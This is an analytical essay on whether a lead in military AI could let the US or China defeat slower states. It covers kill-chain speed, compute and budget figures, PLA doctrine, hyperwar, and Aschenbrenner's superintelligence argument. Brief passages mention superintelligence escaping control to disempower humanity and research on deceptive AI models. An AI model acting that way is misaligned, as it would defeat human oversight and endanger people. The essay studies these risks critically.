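# Could a Lead in Military AI Let a Few Great Powers Defeat Slower States?

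## What the claim says and who has military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work soldiers and analysts would otherwise do, such as sorting drone footage, proposing targets, planning supply routes or steering a drone after its radio link fails. Armed forces have used simple forms of it for decades. The US military used an AI program to plan the transport of troops and supplies in the 1990s, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), a report by a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center. The present wave began in 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to label objects in drone footage because its sensors collected far more footage than its analysts could watch.

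Some strategists claim that military AI will soon let a few states, above all the United States and China, observe, decide and strike so much faster than everyone else that their opponents will lose before they can respond.

The two leading militaries, those of the United States and China, plan as if speed mattered a great deal. The Pentagon's "AI-first" policy covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). China's military expects what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes command, weapons and tempo. *Militarizing AI* (Simpson, Paquette and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on Canadian defence policy, describes a Chinese operational concept from 2021. Under this concept, networked sensors and AI quickly find the weak points in an enemy's forces, such as satellites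 and communication links, and joint forces then strike them.

### One strike, step by step

Two ideas from military theory explain why speed might matter so much. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. Orienting means working out what the observations mean. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation while its opponent is still reacting to the old one. The second idea, the kill chain, is narrower and covers the steps in striking one target. American doctrine lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

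In a hypothetical case, a truck-mounted missile launcher is hidden in a wood. A drone films the wood and an analyst notices a shape under the trees (find). The analyst works out its exact position (fix) and keeps a camera on it in case it moves (track). A commander picks a weapon and confirms that orders and the law allow the attack (target). A crew fires a missile (engage), and someone studies new pictures to learn whether it hit a launcher or a decoy (assess).

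Meanwhile, the launcher's crew goes through its own OODA loop. They hear the drone, judge whether it has seen them, decide to leave and drive off. Suppose this takes them ten minutes, while the attacker needs twelve minutes to find and identify the launcher, three to choose a weapon and approve the strike, and five for the missile's flight. The missile arrives after twenty minutes and hits an empty wood. If software cuts the first step to one minute, the missile arrives after nine minutes and destroys the launcher.

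The invented numbers also show two limits. First, cutting the total from twenty minutes to eleven would not have helped the attacker, because the crew needs only ten minutes to leave. Second, software does not make the missile fly faster. If the crew practised until they could leave in six minutes, the attacker would have one minute for everything before launch, including any human approval. This is why weapons that select their own targets appeal to planners. The Belfer Center's group writes that the designers of these weapons aim to cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds.

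### Three sizes of advantage

An edge in battle is an advantage that wins more engagements, such as destroying more launchers than the enemy does. A larger, war-winning advantage lets a state defeat a given opponent and achieve its political aim with losses it can bear. The largest is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.

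People who argue about military AI often move from one of these to another, but evidence for one does not establish the others. An edge in battle can fail to win a war for ordinary reasons. If a slower state loses 25 launchers a month but builds or imports 30, its force grows even though it loses nearly every duel. It can also hide, spread out, find allies, or refuse to give in for longer than the attacker's voters will tolerate or its treasury can fund. Whether an edge wins the war depends on the opponent and the aim, so the same army may have a war-winning advantage against one neighbour but not another.

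World domination would require still more. The leading state would have to be able to defeat every other state, including nuclear powers and any coalition, before they caught up. Bostrom's argument for how this might happen rests on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, including weapons research, rather than on faster targeting. A drone unit's results in 2026, good or bad, are therefore little evidence of whether such a system could lead to world domination.

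Research has mostly focused on the smallest of the three, tactics. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a scoping study by RAND Europe for the British government, examined AI's effects at the level of whole states. It noted that much of the existing work dealt with tactics or non-military topics, and one of its main findings was "deep uncertainty" about what the effects on states would be.

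### Two kinds of slower state

A slower state is one whose forces decide and act more slowly because it has less AI or uses it less well. It may be a small country facing a great power, as Venezuela was when American forces captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Perry World House reports that the operation used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The raid is weak evidence about AI because the United States could outmatch Venezuela in aircraft, intelligence and special forces without a language model, and knowing that Claude was used does not establish how much it contributed.

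A slower state may also be a great power that trails another. Simpson and colleagues place Russia in the top tier of military AI with the United States and China, but judge that it invests far less than either. They also report that Vladimir Putin sees AI as a way to narrow a growing gap with the West. China trails the United States by a wide margin in computing power.

Every great power that might fall behind in AI has nuclear weapons, while most small states do not. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Ukraine and Venezuela have none, and Iran has no known weapon. North Korea, a poor country with a nuclear arsenal, is the obvious exception. A state that could still retaliate after absorbing a first attack (a second-strike capability) could fall behind in AI without losing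 a war.

### How concentrated the capability is

No public source measures military AI directly, so analysts measure its inputs. The most basic is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which an army needs both to develop AI and to use it in war. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) totals the performance of 500 supercomputers by country. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracking page from the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips, regardless of where they are located, from company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

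Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" AI model releases by country. Curators choose models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are heavily cited. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors at institutions in two countries counts for both.

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Source |
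|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of leading AI chips, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |

South Korea came third in notable models with five, and all of Europe produced two. The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Measured by chip destination, the United States has about seven times China's compute, but it released fewer than twice as many notable models. A count of models doesn't measure their quality, but the contrast suggests that Chinese developers use their chips productively. China may also have more of the top researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) puts 37 percent of the world's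 top AI researchers in Chinese organizations and 32 percent in American ones.

Every row of the table draws on Epoch AI's data, so the rows do not confirm one another independently. The Chinese numbers are also probably too low. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese values as lower bounds because coverage is thin and China's infrastructure is opaque. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign cloud computing that Chinese firms rent. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch also estimates that Google's five million H100-equivalents make up about a quarter of the world's total, so the median would add about three percentage points to China's share and the top of the range about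 eight, which would not close the gap in either case.

Almost none of this compute is military hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, while the share that governments and universities hold has been shrinking. National compute therefore measures what a state could draw on in a war, through contracts or compulsion, rather than what its army uses today. Both leaders also depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

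### What states spend, and what they hide

Spending ought to be a more direct measure, but the worldwide figures cited for it appear to come from one firm's sales forecast, not from defence budgets. The Belfer Center's group writes that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. They took the numbers from Simpson and colleagues, who call them only "worldwide estimates". The last two match a forecast in MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Military Market Size & Share* (2023), a commercial report on the market for military AI software, hardware and services. MarketsandMarkets announced the report on 29 May 2023, so it estimated the 2023 figure with seven months of the year left. Other forecasts differ widely. eWeek's *Military AI Market to Hit $35B by 2035* (2025) gives $13.57 billion for 2023,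 nearly 50% more, but expects the market to reach only $35 billion by 2035.

American budget documents are firmer evidence, although they show only what the Pentagon has requested. For fiscal year 2027 it asked for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Of this, $46 billion would go to a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" of government-owned computing, which DefenseScoop says would cost $29.5 billion in 2027. A further $53.6 billion would go to drones and related systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the office in charge of autonomous systems would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before.

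Much of the $53.6 billion in drone funding would not buy AI. The largest items are unmanned vehicles, defences against drones and logistics, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Collaborative autonomy, the software-heavy work of getting machines to operate together, would get $4.5 billion.

The Pentagon also does not have the money yet. Both the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion are part of a $350 billion package that Congress had not approved as of 14 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The House had proposed $60 billion for the entire package, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's regular defence bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk.

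Before these requests, Simpson and colleagues estimated that the United States spent close to $2 billion a year on military AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The total could therefore be a few billion dollars or, if Congress agrees, many times that, depending on whether it includes drones, data centres and unapproved requests.

There are no comparable documents for China. Simpson and colleagues estimate that its spending is similar to America's, as do some researchers cited in *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. According to the report, nobody can settle the question because governments classify the budgets, many programmes are still in research, and intelligence officers infer their rivals' progress from factory lines, parades and arms deals.

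Secrecy matters here because countries' ranking in weapons may differ from their ranking in chips. After Chinese forces held a parade in September 2025 that included drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets, Pentagon officials concluded that the American combat drone programme was behind China's. They also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones, though Russia barely appears in the figures for compute.

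There is no reliable count of states with military AI programmes either. Simpson and colleagues report that some 60 countries have a national AI strategy and another 15 are working on one, but these strategies are often mainly civilian. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A state can endorse it without having a programme, and China and Russia, which certainly have programmes, did not endorse it. The Times reporters name India, Israel, Iran and Ukraine among the countries investing, and add that widely available technology is making it possible for countries such as Turkey and Pakistan to join them. Chatham House (2026) expects the boom in defence investment to give smaller and middle powers a chance to catch up. On present evidence, two states dominate the inputs to advanced AI, and a much larger, uncounted group is putting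 some form of AI into weapons.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how much military AI matters in war. Believers in "hyperwar", combat too fast for humans to keep up with, argue that the side that decides faster will break its opponent's ability to fight. Others expect little from faster targeting but think superintelligence could make the first state to build it impossible to challenge. Some sceptics focus on weapons and terrain, and argue that a slower state can cancel the advantage affordably with cheap drones, decoys and concealment. Others, who study armies as organizations, argue that training, institutions and human judgement limit what any commander can do with a faster machine.

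## The argument that faster decisions win wars

John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, gave the word "hyperwar" its current meaning in "On Hyperwar", an article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in 2017. They use it for conflict in which human decisions have almost vanished from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. People set broad goals, and machines plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of smaller decisions without human approval. A full cycle of the loop takes a fraction of a second.

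The most obvious benefit of military AI is speed. Human commanders need time to think, get tired and can follow only a few things at once. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware, so Allen and Husain expect practically unlimited capacity to make decisions at every level of command. They also expect many actions to happen at the same moment, which they call concurrency. An army only needs to be stronger than its enemy at the place and time of the fight. If machines can instantly gather scattered drones, strike and scatter them again, a small force can destroy part of a larger one before help arrives, then do the same elsewhere. Once a program has learned to attack air defences, an army can also copy that expertise to every drone of the same type and keep it when a drone is lost.

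Allen and Husain illustrate this with two fictional scenes. In one, set in January 2018, a cyberattack blinds an American destroyer and a swarm of autonomous weapons follows. The crew cannot react in the seconds available, and the captain orders them to abandon ship. In the other, set in May 2027, the destroyer has its own AI, which detects the intrusion within microseconds and warns the fleet. The captain then releases a swarm of defensive drones. The ship still takes three hits and loses sailors, but it survives. Fiction cannot show that any of this would work, but it makes the logic clear, including a point that Allen and Husain do not dwell on. Once both sides fight at machine speed, the defender still suffers losses, but neither side wins quickly.

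### The singularity that Chinese officers expect

Chinese officers were writing about a similar idea at the same time. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) surveys Chinese-language writing on AI by members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Some of them expected a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind can no longer keep up with the fighting. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they supervise machines and keep only the final authority. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, quoted in Paul Scharre's *Hyperwar*, expects people to give up most decisions to machines at that point. Scharre, an American defence analyst, thinks this is unlikely in the near or medium term, and also sees it as a danger for everyone because leaders might lose the ability to stop a war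 they had started.

The singularity belongs to a larger Chinese theory about how warfare develops. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's three stages. Mechanization gives an army modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects the weapons and turns what they sense into digital data. Intelligentization uses AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. China came late to the earlier stages. Kania writes that the PLA failed to keep pace when information technology transformed the American military, and that its officers feared a second "generational gap".

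They also saw an opportunity. Liu Guozhi, who then headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, used a driving phrase that means overtaking on a bend, where a driver who corners well can pass a better car. By this reasoning, an American lead in older weapons counts for less when the nature of war changes, and in AI China started only slightly behind. Kania lists the advantages that might help China overtake the United States: state funding, a large pool of potential talent, huge amounts of data and a national policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces.

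In 2016 the program AlphaGo strengthened the officers' belief by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars on what his defeat meant for war, and one commentary that Kania cites compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. A weakness of this comparison is that both Go players see the whole board and take turns, so AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, not by making more of them. Its victory is evidence about the quality of machine decisions in a game with fixed rules, but hardly any evidence about the value of speed.

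Kania found that in 2017 the PLA had no agreed theory of AI in war and no official strategy for it. Some of the PLA's enthusiasm for AI may also have come from problems with its personnel. The PLA lacks recent combat experience, and its senior commanders tend to bypass subordinates and direct small units themselves. Kania suggests that AI might appeal to such commanders as a way around these weaknesses, although they could also make AI harder to use well.

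### How speed is supposed to produce victory

The speed advantage starts with detection, where software searches images and radar signals for targets faster than analysts can. Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, writes that tools from Project Maven already do this for American forces. Much of the Chinese research that Wang and colleagues reviewed has the same purpose, including work on spotting ships, classifying enemy radars and recognizing flight patterns.

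The next step is choosing a weapon. Two authors from an air defence brigade in China's Eastern Theater Command describe a system that works rather like a taxi app. Commanders publish a list of targets as they appear, instead of assigning a weapon to each one in advance. For each target, software compares the weapons within reach, estimates the damage each would do and assigns one.

A computer can also do this for many targets at once, while a human staff soon builds up a backlog. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

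The last step in the argument is the effect on the enemy commander. Suppose he learns that a bridge is open and orders three launchers across it. By the time his order arrives, the attacker has destroyed the bridge. His next report shows the three launchers waiting on the near bank, so he sends them north, but the attacker has already hit two of them. Each order fit the situation in the report but came too late. Chinese theorists expect this experience to break the commander's will as well as his units. Chris Bassler and Ben Noon report in CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that these theorists want to dominate opposing commanders psychologically by making better and faster decisions.

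### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows how much a delay can matter. A mobile launcher hides in one place for 30 minutes on average, then drives to another. The crew varies the time at random, so the launcher is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already been there (an exponential distribution). If the crew does not know when a drone has seen the launcher, the chance that it is still there *t* minutes after detection is e^(−t/30), where e is about 2.718. If a strike arrives after 60 minutes, the chance that the launcher is still there is e^(−2), or 14%.

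| Time from detection to strike | Chance that the launcher is still there | Launchers that escape, out of 100 detected | Missiles needed per launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14% | 86 | 7.4 |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 28 | 1.4 |
| 1 minute | 97% | 3 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that a missile always destroys a launcher that is still there. Cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes raises the chance of a hit by 58 percentage points. Cutting it from ten minutes to one adds only 25, because an attacker who already hits 72% of the launchers can gain at most 28 more.

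Cutting the time from ten minutes to one saves less than half a missile per launcher, whereas the earlier cut saved six. But it also reduces the number of escaping launchers from 28 to 3. An attacker who wants to wear down an army could be content with ten minutes, while one who cannot tolerate even a few launchers firing back would want to get down to one.

Handling many targets at once, as in Allen and Husain's concurrency, can matter as much as handling one quickly. Suppose drones find 20 of these launchers at the same moment, and the attacker has one team that strikes them in turn, taking ten minutes each. The last strike arrives after 200 minutes, and the team can expect to destroy two or three launchers. If software lets the attacker strike all 20 after ten minutes, the attacker can expect to destroy 14. A single team striking in turn could also expect to destroy about 14 if each strike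 took one minute.

The slower side can respond by moving its launchers more often. The chance that a launcher is still in place depends only on the ratio of the attacker's delay to the launcher's average stay, so if the crew moves every five minutes on average, the chance for an attacker who takes ten minutes falls back to 14%. An attacker who takes one minute would still find the launcher 82% of the time, but would need a weapon nearby, since a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers only 15 kilometres in a minute.

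### The Pentagon's doctrine of speed

By January 2026 the belief in speed had become American policy. The Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on 9 January, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave a speech about them on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), Hegseth tells his commanders that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He wants them to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He also writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

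Under his orders, the department must be able to install the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A new board meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Any office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Seven leading projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to help manage battles. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years".

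Most of these orders concern how quickly the department buys, updates and learns to use software, whereas the launcher example was about how quickly an army decides to fire. An army could install a new model every month and still take an hour to approve a strike. Hegseth connects the two kinds of speed by calling for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which amounts to an OODA loop that takes weeks instead of minutes. Quick updates may well be valuable, for instance when an enemy changes its jamming, but evidence that they help wouldn't show that quicker firing decisions win wars.

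Other officials have repeated the message. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a press release that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to ExecutiveGov. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the acting secretary approved a strategy whose stated aims include faster decision-making.

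Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon make the case even more strongly. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) calls decision speed "a weapons system of its own" and compares it to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the other. Scale AI has a financial interest in this conclusion, since the paper presents the company as the Pentagon's "first-choice partner", and two of the systems it recommends, for alerting commanders to threats and for planning operations, come from the Pentagon's work with industry.

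Scale AI's chess comparison also assumes, without proving it, that a side that decides faster can act faster. A chess player who thinks three times as fast saves time on the clock but still gets one move per turn. To make three moves in a war, a commander needs ships, missiles or troops that can carry out three orders while the enemy carries out one. Scale AI also argues that enemies will not attack if they know that American forces decide faster. But the quality of American software is harder for them to check than the number of American aircraft carriers, which they can count in satellite photographs.

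### What China's military says now

Chinese doctrine has moved in the same direction since Kania's survey. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, traces the change to a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University that made intelligentized warfare the leading model of future conflict. But in 2021, Bassler and Noon still found no settled definition of the term.

More recent writing is about specific uses, above all faster kill chains. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, along with statements by senior officers. During that time the military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, published one or two articles a month on how AI can strengthen kill chains. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills" by systems that shorten the OODA loop. In April 2026 the newspaper called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran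 a turning point, according to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Its commentary described the war as the first in which AI took part in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results, and urged the PLA to hurry. However, China was not fighting in that war, and PLA Daily has an interest in promoting the military's AI programme.

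These articles are better evidence of what Chinese officers want than of what they can do. Wang and colleagues warn that military journals may not reflect how units operate. They also found PLA authors worrying about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what its writers expect. The theory itself also remains unfinished. New regulations order the armed forces to study the "winning mechanisms" of intelligentized warfare, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*.

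Not all Chinese theorists put speed first. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* analyses a March 2026 PLA Daily article on winning by quantity with swarms of cheap drones. If the defender runs out of interceptors, a swarm can overwhelm even a defence that reacts instantly.

### From a faster decision to a won war

The claim that faster decisions win wars needs several things to be true at once, and the evidence for them is uneven.

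The argument requires AI to speed up the whole decision cycle. Wang and colleagues think existing systems are well suited to observing and orienting, which include finding and classifying targets. They doubt that these systems are ready to make complex tactical decisions, because that may require "world models", meaning a reliable grasp of physics, causes and risks. They were judging the AI of late 2025, so their objection may weaken as models improve. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief also identifies the decision as the bottleneck, but it argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, so a rival who removes that person will be faster by orders of magnitude.

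That is true only where the human decision takes up most of the time. If a strike takes ten minutes and human approval takes one of them, removing the human raises the chance of hitting the launcher from 72% to 74%. The argument is much stronger in cyberspace, where no missile has to travel to a target. The Cipher Brief article cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The argument is also strong for missile defence, and armed forces accepted it long ago for decisions that allow only seconds. White points out that the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome already predict where an incoming weapon will be and fire at it automatically.

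The faster decisions also have to be nearly as good as the slower ones. If the ten-minute attacker never mistakes a truck for a launcher, the one-minute attacker loses its whole advantage when it is wrong about a little more than a quarter of its targets. White warns that an enemy could cause such errors by feeding false signals to the software. One of the main disagreements between believers and sceptics is how often machines would make these mistakes in a real war.

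The percentages in the launcher example assume that the attacker has already found the launcher. If decoys and dispersal hide four out of five launchers, even an instant strike destroys no more than a fifth of them, and cutting the delay from ten minutes to one adds five percentage points instead of 25. AI can also help the attacker find more launchers, through better sensors and software, but that is a separate advantage from deciding faster. Reaction time does not matter for some targets, such as minefields and deep bunkers, because they stay in place.

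The argument assumes that an attacker has enough weapons to act on its faster decisions. To strike 20 launchers at once, it needs 20 weapons within range, and it needs more the next day. If software picks targets faster than factories can replace missiles, the stockpile will run out sooner. Proponents of faster decisions give this assumption little attention, although the Pentagon's large request for drones suggests that its planners have noticed the problem.

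The argument also requires the opponent to remain slower. Wang and colleagues expect rivals to speed up their own kill chains or to disrupt and deceive Chinese ones. Bassler and Noon think that American and Chinese efforts may end in parity, with neither side gaining a decisive advantage. The argument therefore applies better to a war between a great power and a small state without advanced AI than to a war between the United States and China, although fear of each other drives both countries' programmes. Parity at machine speed would also be dangerous. White compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Two automated armed forces could escalate a false alarm in the same way before any leader understood what was happening.

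Finally, whether winning engagements wins the war depends on the opponent and the attacker's aim. Speed helps most when the attacker can achieve that aim in days. Hitting 97% of the targets it finds on the first day could be enough for a state to seize an island or destroy a missile force, but it may do little to make a hostile government surrender. Allen and Husain make a plausible case for an edge in battle, especially in the air, at sea and in cyberspace. To show that this edge wins wars, they would also have to explain why the losing side gives in.

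## The argument that superintelligence would put one state beyond challenge

The stronger claim about AI and war rests on how fast a state could invent weapons rather than how fast it could fight. If one state could do fifty years of weapons research in five, its rivals would face weapons decades ahead of their own, however quickly they reacted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a state a couple of years ahead in superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", even if the rival had nuclear weapons. Lawfare reported at the time that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, so he had a financial interest in the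 argument.

The idea has also reached Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AGI means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent humans, and many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

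### From AI research to weapons research

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with AI research. In another chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he points out that AI researchers do their whole job on computers, where they read papers, think of experiments, write code and interpret the results. An AI could therefore take over the job without robots or laboratories, and once one AI could do it, a company could run many copies. He estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company in 2024.

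Better algorithms were already making each unit of computing power about three times as productive every year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit that decade of progress into a year or less. He assumes that about a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, because researchers have to test their ideas and the automated researchers would have no extra chips for experiments. He thinks they would partly make up for this by avoiding bugs and choosing their experiments better.

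Ideas also get harder to find, so this "intelligence explosion" could fizzle out. Aschenbrenner responds with a rough estimate that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. A 100-fold improvement lets the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers. If the next 100-fold improvement takes only ten times as much effort, each round comes sooner than the last, but progress slows if it takes 1,000 times as much.

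The companies' computing power also grew quickly in those four years, which weakens the calculation. Some of the progress that Aschenbrenner credits to researchers may have come from running more experiments, and automated researchers would not necessarily have the same growth in chips. He replies that even a process that eventually stalled could produce a very large one-time gain.

Aschenbrenner expects the superintelligent researchers to turn next to weapons and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A six-month lead equals only five years, so weapons research would have to run at forty times the normal pace for that lead to produce a twenty-year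 gap.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but for a different reason. During an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above that level, and the more advanced AI might find a shortcut such as a crippling cyberattack. A lead of months therefore matters only if such a shortcut works almost at once, whereas a lead of years leaves time to design and build new weapons.

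### How the premises have held up

By late 2026 the early steps of the argument had more support than the later ones. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the dated forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Coding agents have also taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably the start of the feedback loop.

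That fits Aschenbrenner's more cautious timetable, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later it automates over 90% of research and at least triples its pace, and in 2028 or 2029 research reaches ten times the old pace. The evidence so far covers only the first stage, so we can't tell from it whether progress would keep accelerating once people no longer did the research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. So the idea isn't fringe, but the respondents were guessing about a situation nobody has seen.

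The idea that one project would pull far ahead looks weaker than it did when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, explains that some theorists at the time imagined an AI that could improve itself from human level to strong superintelligence in hours or weeks. Today's models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects the same improvement to take months or years. Several projects could then reach strong superintelligence at about the same time, and none would have a massive lead.

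Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been less accurate. He wanted the US government to take charge of the leading AI companies and protect their secrets, because he thought China could otherwise catch up by stealing them. Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner also urged Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI, but Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American lead could last longer than he feared, which would strengthen this part of his argument.

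The argument also requires the leading state to control what it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats belief in such control as the main difference between people who expect one state to dominate and people who expect superintelligence to escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Aschenbrenner is optimistic about control, but Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour by AI models has weakened his case.

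### Four routes to a decisive advantage

A state with superintelligence would still need a way to use it to stop an enemy. Proponents usually suggest a disarming cyberattack, a battlefield on which nothing can hide, new classes of weapon, or robot factories that outproduce everyone else.

A cyberattack needs the fewest materials. Code costs almost nothing to copy, and Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's armed forces before anyone had built a new weapon. But the attacker needs a way into each system, and armed forces keep many critical systems off the internet. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the university, argues that no AI could reliably cross such an "air gap". The Stuxnet worm did cross one to reach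 controls at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive. However, an attacker who has to wait for someone to plug in a drive cannot control the timing, and a disarming attack has to disable thousands of systems at once and keep them disabled until other forces arrive.

The attacker also cannot rehearse on the enemy's real networks without risking discovery, and the defender can use AI to find and fix its own weak points. Weisiger adds that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has a strong motive to try. This is evidence about human hackers, though, and AI models have been improving quickly in hacking tests.

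Making the battlefield transparent would mean finding everything the enemy hides, including quiet submarines and truck-mounted missiles. This takes sensors as well as intelligence. If a submarine's sound fades into the background noise before it reaches a microphone, no program can recover it from the recording, so the searcher would need more microphones across the ocean. Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into enemy territory. Each would need a power source and a way to report its findings without its radio signal revealing it. The attacker would also need weapons within range of the targets, and the enemy could change how it hides. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralize a nuclear arsenal this way.

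New kinds of weapon depend heavily on laboratories and testing. Aschenbrenner's examples of such weapons include engineered diseases, lasers that shoot down any missile, and poison-carrying drones the size of mosquitoes. Pimpale points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, that biological weapons need a laboratory, and that a new weapon may fail the first time an army uses it outside a test. An army also has to fit the weapon into its existing forces.

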